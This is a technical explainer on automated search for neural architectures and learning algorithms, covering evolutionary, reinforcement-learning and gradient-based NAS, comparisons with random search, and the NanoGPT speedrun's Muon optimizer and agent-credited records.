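# What automated search for neural architectures and learning algorithms has discovered

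## What is being searched for, and how a search works

Automated search for neural architectures and learning algorithms uses computer programs to design parts of machine learning systems that people would otherwise design by hand. A program proposes a design, a test scores it, and the score guides the next proposal. The best-known branch is neural architecture search (NAS), which looks for good layouts of neural networks. *Neural Architecture Search* (White, Safari and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea back to at least the late 1980s. It attracted little notice until Barret Zoph and Quoc Le used 800 GPUs, the chips on which most networks train, to find designs that could compete with human ones on two standard benchmarks. Researchers have since applied the same method to other parts of the system, including the rules by which networks learn. In the newest versions, a large language model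 writes the candidate designs.

### The parts that a machine could choose

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. Its basic unit is the neuron, which Petersen and Zech (2024), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, define by a short formula:

output = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b)

Here the x's are the inputs, the w's are weights, b is another adjustable number called the bias, and σ is the activation function, a fixed function applied to the sum. Suppose a neuron has inputs 0.5 and 2, weights 3 and −1, and a bias of 0.2. The sum is −0.3. A common activation function called ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, gives 0. The sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that maps every number to a value between 0 and 1, gives about 0.43. The activation function's graph must not be a straight line, because any chain of plain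 weighted sums is equivalent to a single weighted sum.

A network's architecture is how many layers of neurons it has, how many neurons each layer holds, and which neurons connect to which. Petersen and Zech also count the activation function as part of the architecture, but people often search for it separately. *Build Your Own Neural Network From Scratch* (Donner, Geary and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a network with 26 inputs, five middle layers of 11 neurons and two outputs, in which every neuron feeds every neuron of the next layer. Four whole numbers specify that design, and training sets its 849 weights and biases.

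Training needs a loss, which is a formula for how wrong the network's outputs are. The average squared difference between the output and the right answer is a simple one. Gradient descent then lowers the loss. It computes the gradient, a list with one entry per weight that gives how steeply the loss would rise if that weight grew, and it moves every weight a little in the opposite direction:

new weights = old weights − η × gradient

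The learning rate η sets the size of each step. The optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into steps. The formula above is the simplest optimizer. Others carry over some momentum from earlier steps or, like the widely used Adam, give each weight its own step size.

Donner and colleagues, who write for beginners, repeatedly point out that they could have chosen otherwise. They use the sigmoid because it is smooth and stays between 0 and 1, and they make all the middle layers equally wide and use the squared error because those choices are simplest. A program could make each of these choices. It could try other layouts, build a new activation function from additions, multiplications and exponentials, substitute another loss, or add a line to the optimizer. It could in principle replace gradient descent altogether, though that would be a far deeper change than swapping a sigmoid for ReLU.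 *A Survey on Neural Architecture Search* (Wistuba, Rawat and Pedapati, 2019) describes the field as a search over the decisions that define a network, and also covers searches for activation functions, optimizers and ways of altering the training data.

### Search space, search strategy, evaluator

Elsken, Metzen and Hutter (2019), in *Neural Architecture Search*, divide every method into three parts, and their division works equally well for searches unrelated to architecture. The search space is the set of candidates the search can express. The search strategy is the rule for choosing the next candidate to try. The evaluator, which they call the performance estimation strategy, is the automatic procedure that runs a candidate and returns a score.

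People normally design all three, and the search space has the most influence on what the search can find. Filling it with parts already known to work makes it smaller and easier to search, but Elsken and colleagues warn that this human bias may keep the search from finding building blocks that go beyond what people already know.

Strategies differ in how they use past scores. Random search ignores them. With reinforcement learning, a second network called the controller generates designs, receives their accuracy as a reward, and gradually becomes more likely to generate designs like those that scored well. Evolutionary search makes altered copies of high-scoring candidates.

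Program search guided by language models has the same parts. *Contrastive Concept-Tree Search for LLM-Assisted Algorithm Discovery* (2026) formally defines the space as a set of runnable programs, each scored by an evaluator. In practice, the search reaches only the programs that the language model is likely to write.

### Counting a small space

Suppose an image network has five positions in a row, each holding one of six operations. The operations could be two convolutions of different sizes (a convolution slides a small grid of weights across the image), two forms of pooling (which shrinks each patch of the image to its average or maximum), an ordinary fully connected layer, and an operation that passes the data through unchanged. The choice at each position is independent, so the search space contains 6⁵ = 7,776 networks.

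If one GPU takes an hour to train and score a network, testing all 7,776 networks would take 324 days on one GPU, or a little over three days on a hundred. A well-funded laboratory could do that. But with ten positions instead of five, there are about 60 million networks, and testing them all would take one GPU about 6,900 years.

In *NAS-Bench-201*, Dong and Yang (2020) built a real space about the size of the toy one. Each design has six connections, and each connection carries one of five operations, which makes 15,625 networks. They trained every network on three image datasets and published the results, so anyone can now test a search strategy by looking up scores instead of training networks. Most spaces are far too large to train every design. White and colleagues give about 10¹⁸ designs for the popular DARTS space and 10³⁵ for the NASNet space. If each design took an hour to train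 on one GPU, a million GPUs would need more than a hundred million years to train all the designs in the DARTS space.

A search therefore evaluates only a sample of the space. Even random sampling can work well, since White and colleagues note that the best of *k* random draws will on average fall in the top 100/*k* per cent of the space. A hundred draws from the toy space take 100 GPU-hours instead of 7,776 and should turn up a network among the best 78 or so. That is good enough if the best network is only slightly better than the seventy-eighth, which may be the case in a space where a person has already removed most of the bad options. A cleverer strategy should therefore be judged by how much it improves on random sampling.

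### An evolutionary loop, step by step

Evolution is the most common search strategy in this history, from the first architecture searches to those that use language models. *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search* (Real, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2018) used a simple version. It searched the NASNet space, where each candidate is a small wiring diagram, called a cell, that the final network repeats many times.

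1. The program draws 100 random designs, trains each one, and records its accuracy on images held back from training. These 100 are the population.
2. It makes 25 random draws from the population and takes the most accurate design among them as the parent.
3. It copies the parent and makes one small random change, a mutation. Usually it either replaces one operation with another or reconnects one input to a different place in the cell.
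4. It trains the altered copy, the child, and scores it in the same way.
5. It adds the child to the population and discards the oldest member, however good that member is.
6. It goes back to step 2, and stops once it has trained 20,000 designs. The result is the most accurate design it has seen at any point.

The second step exploits what the search has found so far, and the third explores. The number of designs drawn, 25, sets the balance between the two. If the program drew only one design, it would choose the parent regardless of score; if it drew very many, nearly all children would descend from the current best design. The novelty was to discard the oldest design instead of the worst, as earlier methods had done, and Real and colleagues argue that this keeps the search from narrowing too early to a few good designs.

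Nothing in the loop represents why a parent is good. In the toy space above, a mutation changes one of the five positions to one of the five other operations, so each network has 25 neighbours, and at most five well-chosen mutations could turn any network into any other. But the search mutates networks at random, and a line of descent continues only if each new network scores well enough to become a parent.

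The run covered 20,000 of roughly 10³⁵ candidates. It took 450 GPUs about seven days, or a little under four GPU-hours per candidate.

Searches that use language models keep the same loop but change the third step, so that the model rewrites a program instead of the search altering it at random. *The Little Scientist* (2026) describes two such systems, both from Google DeepMind. In FunSearch, the model mutates short fragments of code, guided by a single score, and AlphaEvolve extends this to entire codebases. Because a single score doesn't show where to look next, AlphaEvolve keeps several populations in parallel to maintain variety. The size of a search then depends on both the number of independent runs and the length of each. *Evolution or Illusion* (2026) writes the budget as runs × iterations, so 1,000 proposals could be used for one run of 1,000 rounds or ten runs of 100.

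### Proxy tasks

Four GPU-hours is very little for training a competitive image network, even by 2018 standards. It was enough for Real and colleagues because during the search they trained only small versions of the networks, with few cells and narrow layers, for 25 passes over CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 tiny pictures. Afterwards they enlarged the best 20 designs from each run and trained them for 600 passes. They also scaled designs up for ImageNet, which has 1.2 million much bigger pictures.

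The small, quick stand-in is called a proxy task. Elsken and colleagues list the usual ways to save computation: shorter training, less data, lower-resolution images and smaller networks. If all 20,000 candidates had received 600 passes instead of 25, the search would have taken about 24 times as long, or 168 days on the same 450 GPUs, even with the networks kept small.

A proxy normally underestimates the final score, which does no harm as long as it ranks the candidates correctly. But if one network learns fast and then stalls, while another starts slowly and ends up better, a 25-pass test will rank the first higher. Elsken and colleagues report evidence that rankings can change dramatically when the proxy differs too much from the full test. A gain on a proxy also may or may not hold up in much larger training runs. This question, called transfer to scale, matters more for AI progress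 than the score the search reports.

A second, more ordinary hazard is that the top scorer out of thousands tends to have been partly lucky. Dong and Yang therefore split their data into three sets. The training set is used to train the network, the validation set to choose the winner, and the test set only to evaluate that winner at the end.

### How search differs from training and from tuning

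Training also looks for something, namely good weights, and it is easy to confuse with architecture search. White and colleagues separate the two by writing one problem inside another:

choose *a* in *A* to minimize L_val(w\*(*a*), *a*), where w\*(*a*) is the *w* that minimizes L_train(*w*, *a*)

*A* is the search space and *a* is one architecture in it. The second half of the line is ordinary training: hold the architecture fixed and adjust the weights *w* until the loss on the training data is as low as possible. The first half is the search, which compares architectures by their loss on validation data after each has had its training. In the example from Donner and colleagues, training moves 849 numbers, many times over, with a gradient to show the way for each of them. A search over the four whole numbers that fix the layout typically has no gradient. In its plainest form it gets one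 score per complete training run, and for this reason it is so much more expensive. (Some later methods blur the line by training many architectures at once with shared weights.)

Hyperparameter tuning happens at the same outer level as the search. Hyperparameters are settings that someone fixes before training begins, such as the learning rate or the number of examples in each batch. White and colleagues distinguish the two by the shape of the space. In tuning, the range of one setting usually does not depend on the value of another, so the space is a simple grid of options, whereas an architecture search typically explores wiring diagrams. The two overlap, and some researchers treat architecture search as a special case of tuning. One well-known search varied only the depth, width and image resolution of a fixed layout, and White and colleagues remark that one could just as well call it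 tuning. The toy space is also close to tuning, because its five positions never change their order or connections, and a search can only choose what goes in each one. Dong and Yang's space allows slightly more, because one of its five operations changes the layout by deleting a connection. The word "discovered" can therefore refer to anything from choosing the size of a fixed layout to finding a new wiring diagram.

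### Why the record matters

Some forecasts of very fast AI progress assume that AI will replace today's methods with a new learning paradigm, meaning a different basic account of what a system adjusts, by what rule and from what signal. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) names four possible routes from human-level AI to superintelligence, including paradigm shifts and recursive improvement, in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander puts the chance of an advance as large as the language model within three years at about 25%, and expects a shorter wait once AI systems contribute to the research. Jack Clark, in *Automating AI Research* (2026), thinks it more than 60% likely that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor with no human involved,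 although that successor might well be a better-tuned system of the same kind. *Grounded Scaling* (2026) cites a 2020 search for learning algorithms as an example of recursive self-improvement. Machines have been proposing and testing pieces of learning systems since the late 1980s, and far more often since Zoph and Le's search drew attention to the idea. Their discoveries are some of the most direct evidence of how far from existing methods such a process can get.

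## Tuning, recombination, new component, new paradigm

Four grades of novelty are enough to classify how far a machine's discovery lies from existing methods, from tuning, such as a better learning rate, to a new paradigm, such as a replacement for deep learning. A design's grade depends only on what it contains that earlier designs did not, regardless of how well it works or how hard it was to find.

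| Grade | What is new | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Tuning | The value of a setting | Every part, and how the parts connect |
| Recombination | The arrangement of the parts, or the place where someone uses a known part | Every part has a precedent |
| New component | At least one part without a precedent | The basic account of how the system learns |
| New paradigm | What the system adjusts, by what rule, or from what kind of signal | Possibly nothing |

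A change is tuning if it only gives a new value to something the old program already had, such as the learning rate or the width of a layer. It is recombination if it changes the list of parts by taking an operation from one published network and putting it into another. It is a new component if it adds an operation that no earlier system had. The line between recombination and a new component depends on how finely operations are broken down, because every formula consists of basic steps such as addition and multiplication, and none of those are new. A workable convention is to call a part known if earlier work describes the same operation used for the same purpose.

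The last category is a new learning paradigm. Today's paradigm has three parts: it adjusts weights, it does so by gradient descent, and it learns from errors on examples. A new paradigm replaces at least one of these with something no earlier learning system used. An optimizer that turns the gradient into a step in a new way, or a new loss that uses the same examples, replaces none of them.

### Human inventions at the borders

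The Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, was introduced in 2017. Its central operation, attention, processes each word in a text using information from the other words, weighted by how relevant they appear. Translation networks had already used attention for about three years, as an addition to a recurrent network, which reads a text one word after another. The Transformer kept attention and dropped recurrence. Judged by its parts, it is mostly a recombination, though someone who gives more weight to how it runs several attention operations in parallel could call it a new component.

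Astral Codex Ten ranks the Transformer much higher, on a short list of landmark discoveries from the neural networks of the 1950s to chain of thought in 2024, and treats an advance of that size as a new paradigm. The blog measures such changes by how far back the old and new systems share a common ancestor. People who call for a new paradigm disagree about how far back that is. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, thinks the field went wrong at language models but that the first human-level AI may still use deep learning. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus expects a mixture of deep learning and something else. LeCun's new paradigm might therefore count as only a new component on the four-grade scale.

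Residual connections, introduced in 2015, are a smaller idea. A layer that used to compute f(x) now computes x + f(x), so its input also passes straight through. This gives the training signal a path back through the network on which no layer can shrink it, and it made networks of a hundred layers or more trainable. A few months earlier, highway networks had mixed x and f(x) in proportions that the network learned. Residual connections fix both proportions at one. By a strict standard that change could count as tuning, though most researchers would surely call it a new component. Residual connections are still in use. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), which describes a Chinese language model, presents one of its main changes as a way to strengthen "conventional residual connections".

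Reinforcement learning on reasoning is harder to classify. A language model writes out its steps on a problem with a checkable answer, and training makes those steps more likely if the answer is right. This is a recombination, because reinforcement learning is decades old and developers were already applying it to chatbots in 2022, with human ratings as the reward. But one could reasonably call it a new paradigm for language models, though not for the field, because these models had until then learned mainly by imitating text, and success at a task is a different kind of signal.

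The same ambiguity affects deep learning. Astral Codex Ten dates neural networks to the 1950s, networks with several layers to 1967 and "modern deep learning" to 2010. The main parts and the training rule were old by 2010, but they began to work well with more data and faster chips. A field can evidently replace its dominant method without anyone inventing a new kind of learning then.

### The NanoGPT speedrun and Muon

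The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest described in *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, 2024), offers many smaller cases. Entrants train a language model on eight Nvidia H100 GPUs and try to reach a loss of 3.28 on held-out web text as fast as possible. At that loss, the model gives the correct next token (a word or piece of a word) a probability of about 1 in 27 on average. The starting point was a 45-minute run that reproduced GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters.

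Entrants may change almost anything except the stream of training and test text. Because results vary from run to run, they must submit enough runs to show, at the 1 per cent significance level, that the average loss meets the target. After the twenty-first record, the organizers also banned some compiler settings that saved a few seconds but could make preparation take more than half an hour. BlinkDL's *Modded-NanoGPT-RWKV* preserves an earlier set of rules, which also limited the model to 124 million active parameters per token. That limit was no longer in the rules by February 2025.

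The contest's best-known product is Muon, an optimizer that set the third record in October 2024. Unlike most optimizers, which treat each weight separately, Muon treats all the weights between two layers as one matrix, in the following steps.

1. It averages recent gradients into a matrix M, as other optimizers with momentum do.
2. Any matrix can be written as M = UΣVᵀ, where U and V only rotate and Σ lists how strongly M acts in each direction. Muon sets all these strengths to roughly one, which leaves UVᵀ.
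3. It moves the weights by UVᵀ times the learning rate.

If M has a strength of 5 in one direction and 0.1 in another, ordinary gradient descent with momentum moves the weights almost entirely in the first. Muon moves them about equally in both.

Computing U and V exactly would take too long, so Muon first scales M down so that no strength exceeds one, then applies a polynomial five times. Each pass turns a strength s into 3.4445s − 4.7750s³ + 2.0315s⁵. A strength of 0.1 becomes 0.34, then 0.99, 0.71, 1.11 and 0.71. The values never settle at one, but Jordan reports that this hardly matters as long as they end up between about 0.7 and 1.1.

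How new was this? Jordan traces the fast iteration to a 2024 paper by Jeremy Bernstein and Laker Newhouse, who had proposed it for Shampoo, an optimizer from 2018. Shampoo multiplies the gradient by matrices that summarize past gradients. Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026), in *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, show that if one switches off the averaging over the past, Shampoo's step for a gradient G is

(GGᵀ)^(−1/4) G (GᵀG)^(−1/4) = UVᵀ

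which is Muon's step without momentum. David Carlson and colleagues had trained networks with steps of this kind in 2015. In 2022 Mark Tuddenham and colleagues combined them with momentum, but they applied the momentum after the matrix operation and used a slow exact method, and in their best setup a well-tuned older optimizer beat theirs. Muon reversed the order and used the fast iteration. By the convention above it is a recombination, with some careful tuning of the polynomial. Someone who counts the working combination as a single part would call it a new component, and it isn't obvious that this is wrong, since the earlier versions had failed to catch on.

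### Seventy-seven records

In April 2026 METR, a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, published a classification of all 77 speedrun records set between May 2024 and March 2026. Over that period, 36 contributors cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup. A METR researcher went through the code changes with Claude Code, an AI coding assistant, and graded each record on depth (how non-obvious the idea is) and provenance (where the idea came from).

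| Scale | Level | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | Shallow | A changed setting, a new library version or similar | Lowering a cap on the model's output scores from 30 to 15 |
| Depth | Moderate | A non-trivial adaptation that takes expertise | Raising the batch size in three phases |
| Depth | Deep | A novel idea, or a non-obvious transfer from another area | Bigram Hash Embedding, which adds information about pairs of tokens at every layer |
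| Depth | Breakthrough | New research that others adopt widely | Muon |
| Provenance | Imported | A technique straight from a paper or library | Switching to the Flash Attention 3 library |
| Provenance | Adapted | Earlier work with significant changes | Applying the skip connections of a design called U-net to a Transformer |
| Provenance | Invented | An idea that originated in the speedrun | Paired Head Attention, a new form of attention |

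The top of the depth scale falls well short of a new paradigm, since Muon still follows the gradient of a loss. The definition of a breakthrough also includes wide adoption, so the scale measures success as well as novelty.

Shallow and moderate ideas together account for a speedup of roughly 21 times out of the total of 31. Speedups multiply, so halving the time and then cutting the result to a third gives a speedup of six. Logarithms turn this multiplication into addition, which allows the credit to be divided into shares. Since log 21 / log 31 is about 0.89, shallow and moderate ideas contributed 89 per cent of the progress. Deep ideas and breakthroughs contributed the remaining factor of about 1.5, or 11 per cent.

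Imported ideas contributed a factor of 6.7, adapted ideas 3.0 and invented ideas 1.6. Multiplied together, these give about 32, which matches the total apart from rounding. On a logarithmic scale, they account for about 55, 32 and 14 per cent of the total.

The share of inventions is small partly because of timing. Only one of the first 20 records, Muon, was an invention, while contributors caught up with published research. About 19 of the next 57, or a third, were inventions. Muon's record cut the time from 31.4 minutes to 24.9, a factor of 1.26, which leaves a factor of only about 1.27 for all the later inventions together, or a little over 1 per cent each. But the other records of the same period gained about as much each, because by then the run took only three minutes and the easy savings had already been made.

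The shares also depend heavily on individual judgements. If another grader moved Muon from "invented" to "adapted", which its roots in earlier work would justify, the share of inventions would fall from 14 per cent to about 7 per cent.

Four of the 77 records credit an AI agent alongside a human. Hiverge improved how the run divides work among the GPUs and added gates to skip connections. Locus merged several steps of the loss calculation into one, and Aster improved how the code reads memory. Station raised the minimum learning rate and began training on shorter sequences. It also found that the compiled code had been ignoring one setting, a bug that people had missed for months. METR graded all four records as shallow or moderate, and as imported or adapted.

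The METR researcher warns against concluding that agents have shallower ideas than people, since the agents' four records look much like a random handful of recent human ones. If a third of recent records are inventions, four chosen at random will include no invention about one time in five. The public history also doesn't show how closely people directed the agents, how much computation the agents used or how many of their attempts failed, and it leaves out failed human ideas too. The relevant ideas may have been in the training data of the agents' underlying models, which makes even a good contribution hard to interpret. Training a model of 124 million parameters is also a small part of AI research, and what helps at that size may not help at a thousand times the size.

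### Novelty and usefulness are separate measures

Jordan's table of records shows only a weak link between how new a change is and how much it helps. The second record, which combined a better learning rate with a known way of encoding word order, made the run 1.43 times as fast, a larger gain than Muon's. Adopting FlexAttention, a newly released software tool, also gave a factor of 1.43, and upgrading the PyTorch library gave 1.09. In Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, 153 agent runs on a related contest produced no fundamentally new method, yet the best of them closed 81.7 per cent of the gap between the baseline and the human record. Paired Head Attention, by contrast, is new but has so far mattered mainly to the speedrun.

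A machine's discovery therefore needs testing on both counts. Five checks cover most of what can go wrong:

1. Could the search space express anything outside known families of designs?
2. Does the find beat random search and well-tuned baselines?
3. Did earlier literature already contain it?
4. Does the gain survive in much larger training runs?
5. Has anyone adopted it?

A search that only arranges known operations can produce at most a recombination. Even the speedrun's permissive rules exclude some ideas. In January 2025, one entrant reached the target in 2.77 minutes, faster than the official record of 2.99, by changing how the text is split into tokens. The run did not count because the rules do not allow that change.

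A poorly tuned baseline can make a new optimizer look better than it is. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, compared ten newer optimizers with AdamW, the standard version of Adam, and tuned each one separately. Many earlier papers had claimed speedups of up to two times. Wen and colleagues found that adjusting only the learning rate in a popular AdamW recipe could double its speed on a small model, and that no rival was more than 1.4 times as fast as a properly tuned AdamW. Muon was among the fastest. Jordan, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Muon optimizer*, claim that it uses data over 30 per cent more efficiently, which is about what Wen and colleagues measured for small models. The speedrun also gives some protection against weak baselines, since anyone who could tune AdamW to match Muon would set a record by taking Muon out.

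Earlier literature is the hardest to check, because the same operation can appear under another name or in another field. Muon's developers did not add Carlson's work to their account of its predecessors until July 2025. Some ideas never appear in a paper. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, many of the changes that cut the speedrun time from 3 minutes to 2 minutes 20 seconds in 2025 had not appeared outside its code repository. A model exposed to the repository could reproduce them, and someone who searched only published papers would mistake them for the model's inventions.

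The evidence on whether Muon keeps its advantage over AdamW in larger models is mixed. Wen and colleagues found that the advantage shrank from 1.4 times at 100 million parameters to 1.1 times at 1.2 billion. If that decline continued, Muon would have no advantage at the size of a leading model. But Khona and colleagues trained models of up to 72 billion parameters and found Muon consistently ahead. They used batches of up to 100 million tokens, at which AdamW deteriorated, so batch size probably matters as well as model size. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) reports that Muon needs 10 to 15 per cent less training data, and that its advantage holds or grows as batches get bigger.

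Muon also needed changes to work at larger scale. According to *MuonAll* (2025), the Chinese company Moonshot AI added weight decay, which steadily pulls the weights towards zero, and rescaled the steps before training a 16-billion-parameter model on 5.7 trillion tokens. *Dion3* (2026) attributes part of Moonshot's later success at a trillion parameters to the software of the time, which happened to store data in a way that suited Muon, and to the model consisting mostly of small matrices. A discovery can thus fail at scale for engineering reasons unrelated to the idea.

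Adoption is the most practical test, since companies that spend heavily on training have a strong incentive to use what works. DeepSeek (2026) used Muon for a 1.6-trillion-parameter model, *Gram Newton-Schulz* names Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-5 as other models trained with it, and PyTorch now includes it as a standard option. Most of the other optimizers with similar or larger claimed speedups had found no such use when Wen and colleagues surveyed them. But Muon took about 18 months to go from a speedrun record to DeepSeek's model, so a discovery from late 2026 could be just as good and still have no users.

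## Neural architecture search

Between 2016 and 2018, the compute needed for a neural architecture search fell from thousands of GPU-days (one GPU running for one day) to a few, with little loss of accuracy. Researchers then tested how much of the accuracy came from the search strategy, and found that choosing architectures at random did nearly as well.

Most of the early work used two small benchmarks. On CIFAR-10, the score is the percentage of test pictures that a network misclassifies. On Penn Treebank, a collection of newspaper text, the network predicts the next word and the score is perplexity. Lower perplexity is better, and a perplexity of 60 means the network predicts as well as if it were guessing among 60 equally likely words.

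### From whole networks to cells

Zoph and Le (2016), in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, treated a network's layout as a string of choices. Their controller generated the string one choice at a time: the height and width of a layer's filters, the number of filters, and which earlier layers feed into the layer.

1. The controller draws a design, making each choice according to its current probabilities.
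2. The program trains that design for 50 passes over CIFAR-10. The reward R is the cube of the best validation accuracy in the last five passes.
3. The program subtracts a baseline b, a running average of earlier results.
4. It moves the controller's weights in the direction (R − b) × Σ ∇ log P(choice), where the sum runs over all the choices in the design.

Suppose a design is 93 per cent accurate and earns a reward of 0.80, against a baseline of 0.73. Because the reward is above the baseline, the update makes every choice in that design slightly more likely, even the choices that contributed nothing. It takes thousands of designs to separate the useful choices from the rest, which is one reason the method needs so much computation.

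Zoph and Le trained 12,800 networks, 800 at a time. The best had 39 layers and an error of 4.47 per cent. Zoph and Le had made several decisions for the controller, such as where to put two pooling layers, and they later added 40 filters to every layer by hand, which cut the error to 3.65 per cent. The most similar human design had an error of 3.74 per cent, and a newer version of it had 3.46 per cent. When the controller also had to choose how far each filter moves between positions, the error rose from 5.50 to 6.01 per cent, because the larger space was harder to search. On Penn Treebank, the same method produced a recurrent cell with a perplexity of 62.4, compared with 66.0 for the best earlier network. The cell's first few steps closely resemble those of the LSTM, a human design from 1997.

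In *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition*, Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues (2017) narrowed the search. They had noticed that successful human-designed networks repeat one motif many times, so they searched only for the repeated cell and fixed the outer network by hand. The controller designs a normal cell, which preserves the size of the image, and a reduction cell, which halves its height and width. Each cell has five blocks. For each block, the controller picks two inputs, an operation to apply to each, and whether to add or concatenate the results. It chooses from 13 operations, which the researchers selected for "their prevalence in the CNN literature" (a CNN is a network built from convolutions).

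The search took 500 GPUs four days. Its best result, NASNet-A, had an error of 3.41 per cent on CIFAR-10 with 3.3 million parameters. Adding cutout, which blanks out a random square in each training picture, lowered the error to 2.65 per cent. An enlarged NASNet-A classified 82.7 per cent of ImageNet pictures correctly, 1.2 points better than the best published human design and with 28 per cent less computation. It matched an unpublished human design that needed nearly twice as much computation.

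Real and colleagues then used their evolutionary loop on essentially the same search space. Their AmoebaNet-A reached 82.8 per cent accuracy on ImageNet at about the same size as NASNet-A, and 83.9 per cent when made five times larger. They also ran evolution, reinforcement learning and random search five times each under identical conditions. Evolution found good designs sooner, reinforcement learning had caught up by the end, and both beat random search.

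### Sharing weights

All these searches trained each candidate from scratch and then discarded its weights. *Efficient Neural Architecture Search via Parameter Sharing* (Pham, Guan and colleagues, 2018) introduced ENAS, a method that reuses weights across candidates. ENAS represents the whole search space as one large graph, in which every candidate is a subset of the connections. Two candidates that use the same convolution in the same place share its weights.

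ENAS alternates between two phases. In the first, it makes one pass through the training data, sampling a design from the controller for each batch and updating only the shared weights that the design uses. In the second, it freezes those weights and trains the controller for about 2,000 steps, scoring each design on a batch of validation images without further training. At the end, it samples several designs, picks the one that scores best on a single validation batch, and trains it from scratch. A search took less than 16 hours on one GPU.

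Liu, Simonyan and Yang (2018), in *DARTS*, removed the controller as well. Instead of choosing one operation for each connection, DARTS applies all of them at once and mixes the outputs:

mixed output = Σ pₖ × oₖ(x), where pₖ = exp(αₖ) / Σ exp(αⱼ)

Here the o's are the candidate operations, and each α is an adjustable number. The formula for p, called a softmax, turns the α's into positive shares that add up to 1. If a convolution has α = 1, pooling has α = 0 and passing the data through unchanged has α = −1, the shares are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Because the shares change smoothly with the α's, the search can follow a gradient in the space of designs.

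Solving the nested problem exactly would mean retraining the weights after every small change to the α's, so DARTS takes a shortcut.

1. It adjusts the α's to lower the validation loss. In place of fully trained weights it uses w − ξ∇L_train(w, α), the current weights after one more training step of size ξ.
2. It adjusts the actual weights w to lower the training loss, and returns to the first step.
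3. When the search ends, it keeps the operation with the largest share on each connection, keeps the two strongest connections into each node of an image cell, and trains the resulting network from scratch.

DARTS depends on keeping the two sets of data separate. When Liu and colleagues alternately fitted the α's and the weights to the combined data, the error rose to 4.16 per cent, worse than random search. The last step is also a weak point, because DARTS optimizes a mixture but outputs a network that contains only part of it. *Bilevel Optimization for Neural Architecture Search* (2026) notes that most methods of this type are also limited to searching for a cell, to keep the mixture manageable.

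The table compares these searches on CIFAR-10. The last column comes from Liu and colleagues, who trained the competing cells in their own setup. The compute figures are only roughly comparable because the GPUs differed.

| Search | Strategy | GPU-days | Published error without cutout (%) | Error with cutout in a common setup (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First controller | Reinforcement learning | 11,200 to 22,400 | 4.47 | – |
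| NASNet-A | Reinforcement learning, cells | 2,000 | 3.41 | 2.83 |
| AmoebaNet-A | Evolution, cells | 3,150 | 3.34 | 3.12 |
| ENAS | Reinforcement learning, shared weights | 0.5 per run | 3.54 | 2.91 |
| DARTS | Gradient descent | 4 | – | 2.76 |
| Best of 24 random cells | Random | 4 | – | 3.29 |

The first row gives a range because White and colleagues report two weeks for the original search, while Zoph and colleagues report 28 days. The bottom row is more important. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test pictures, so each of the four searched cells classifies between 17 and 53 more of them correctly than the best of 24 random cells.

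### Comparing the search with random choice

The early papers had used weak random baselines. Pham and colleagues compared their perplexity of 55.8 with the 81.2 of a single random recurrent cell. Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, gave random search the same advantages as competing methods. They trained one set of shared weights, drawing a new random design for every batch, then used those weights to score 2,000 random designs and retrained the best. This reached a perplexity of 55.5 on Penn Treebank, against 55.7 for DARTS, with slightly less computation. A repeat with new random seeds gave 56.5, so the two methods are best regarded as tied.

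Li and Talwalkar had tuned their method, which could have given it an advantage. But with DARTS's settings, random search averaged 65.9 at an intermediate stage, compared with 66.0 for their reruns of DARTS. Even random search without shared weights, which stopped unpromising designs early, reached 56.4 after trying more than 300 designs. A human-designed LSTM with an improved output layer beat all of them, at 54.4. Li and Talwalkar also checked 12 recent NAS papers and found that none had released everything needed to reproduce its results exactly.

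Yu, Sciuto and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating The Search Phase of Neural Architecture Search*, used an even simpler baseline. They ran each search ten times with different seeds, and for each run they drew one random design and trained it in the same way. This baseline involves no selection, so it measures the average performance of designs in the space. One of the methods, NAO, trains a network to predict how well a design will perform. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the method were equal to random sampling.

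| Method | Penn Treebank perplexity | p-value | CIFAR-10 accuracy (%) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ENAS | 59.88 ± 1.92 | 0.73 | 96.79 ± 0.11 | 0.01 |
| DARTS | 60.61 ± 2.54 | 0.62 | 96.62 ± 0.23 | 0.20 |
| NAO | 61.99 ± 1.95 | 0.02 | 96.86 ± 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Random | 60.13 ± 0.65 | – | 96.44 ± 0.19 | – |

On Penn Treebank, the only significant difference is that NAO did worse than random sampling. Yu and colleagues conclude that no method significantly outperforms random sampling, but by their own p-values, ENAS and NAO did so on CIFAR-10. Those gains are probably real, but they are tiny, at 0.35 and 0.42 percentage points.

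Weight sharing explains part of the failure. Yu and colleagues took search spaces small enough to measure every design properly and compared the true ranking with the ranking under shared weights. Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated, was −0.004 for recurrent cells and 0.195 for image cells. A tau of 0.195 means that shared weights put about 60 per cent of pairs in the right order, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The search strategies therefore had almost no useful information to learn from. When Yu and colleagues turned weight sharing off for image cells, the same strategies clearly beat random sampling.

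The other part of the explanation is that networks in the search space differ little in accuracy. Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019), in *NAS Evaluation Is Frustratingly Hard*, fully trained 214 random networks from the DARTS space. Their accuracies ranged from 96.18 to 97.56 per cent, with an average of 97.03. Using a deliberately poor set of operations instead shifted the distribution down by only 0.18 points. Changing the random seed alone moved a network's accuracy by 0.13 points on average, enough to reorder many of the candidates.

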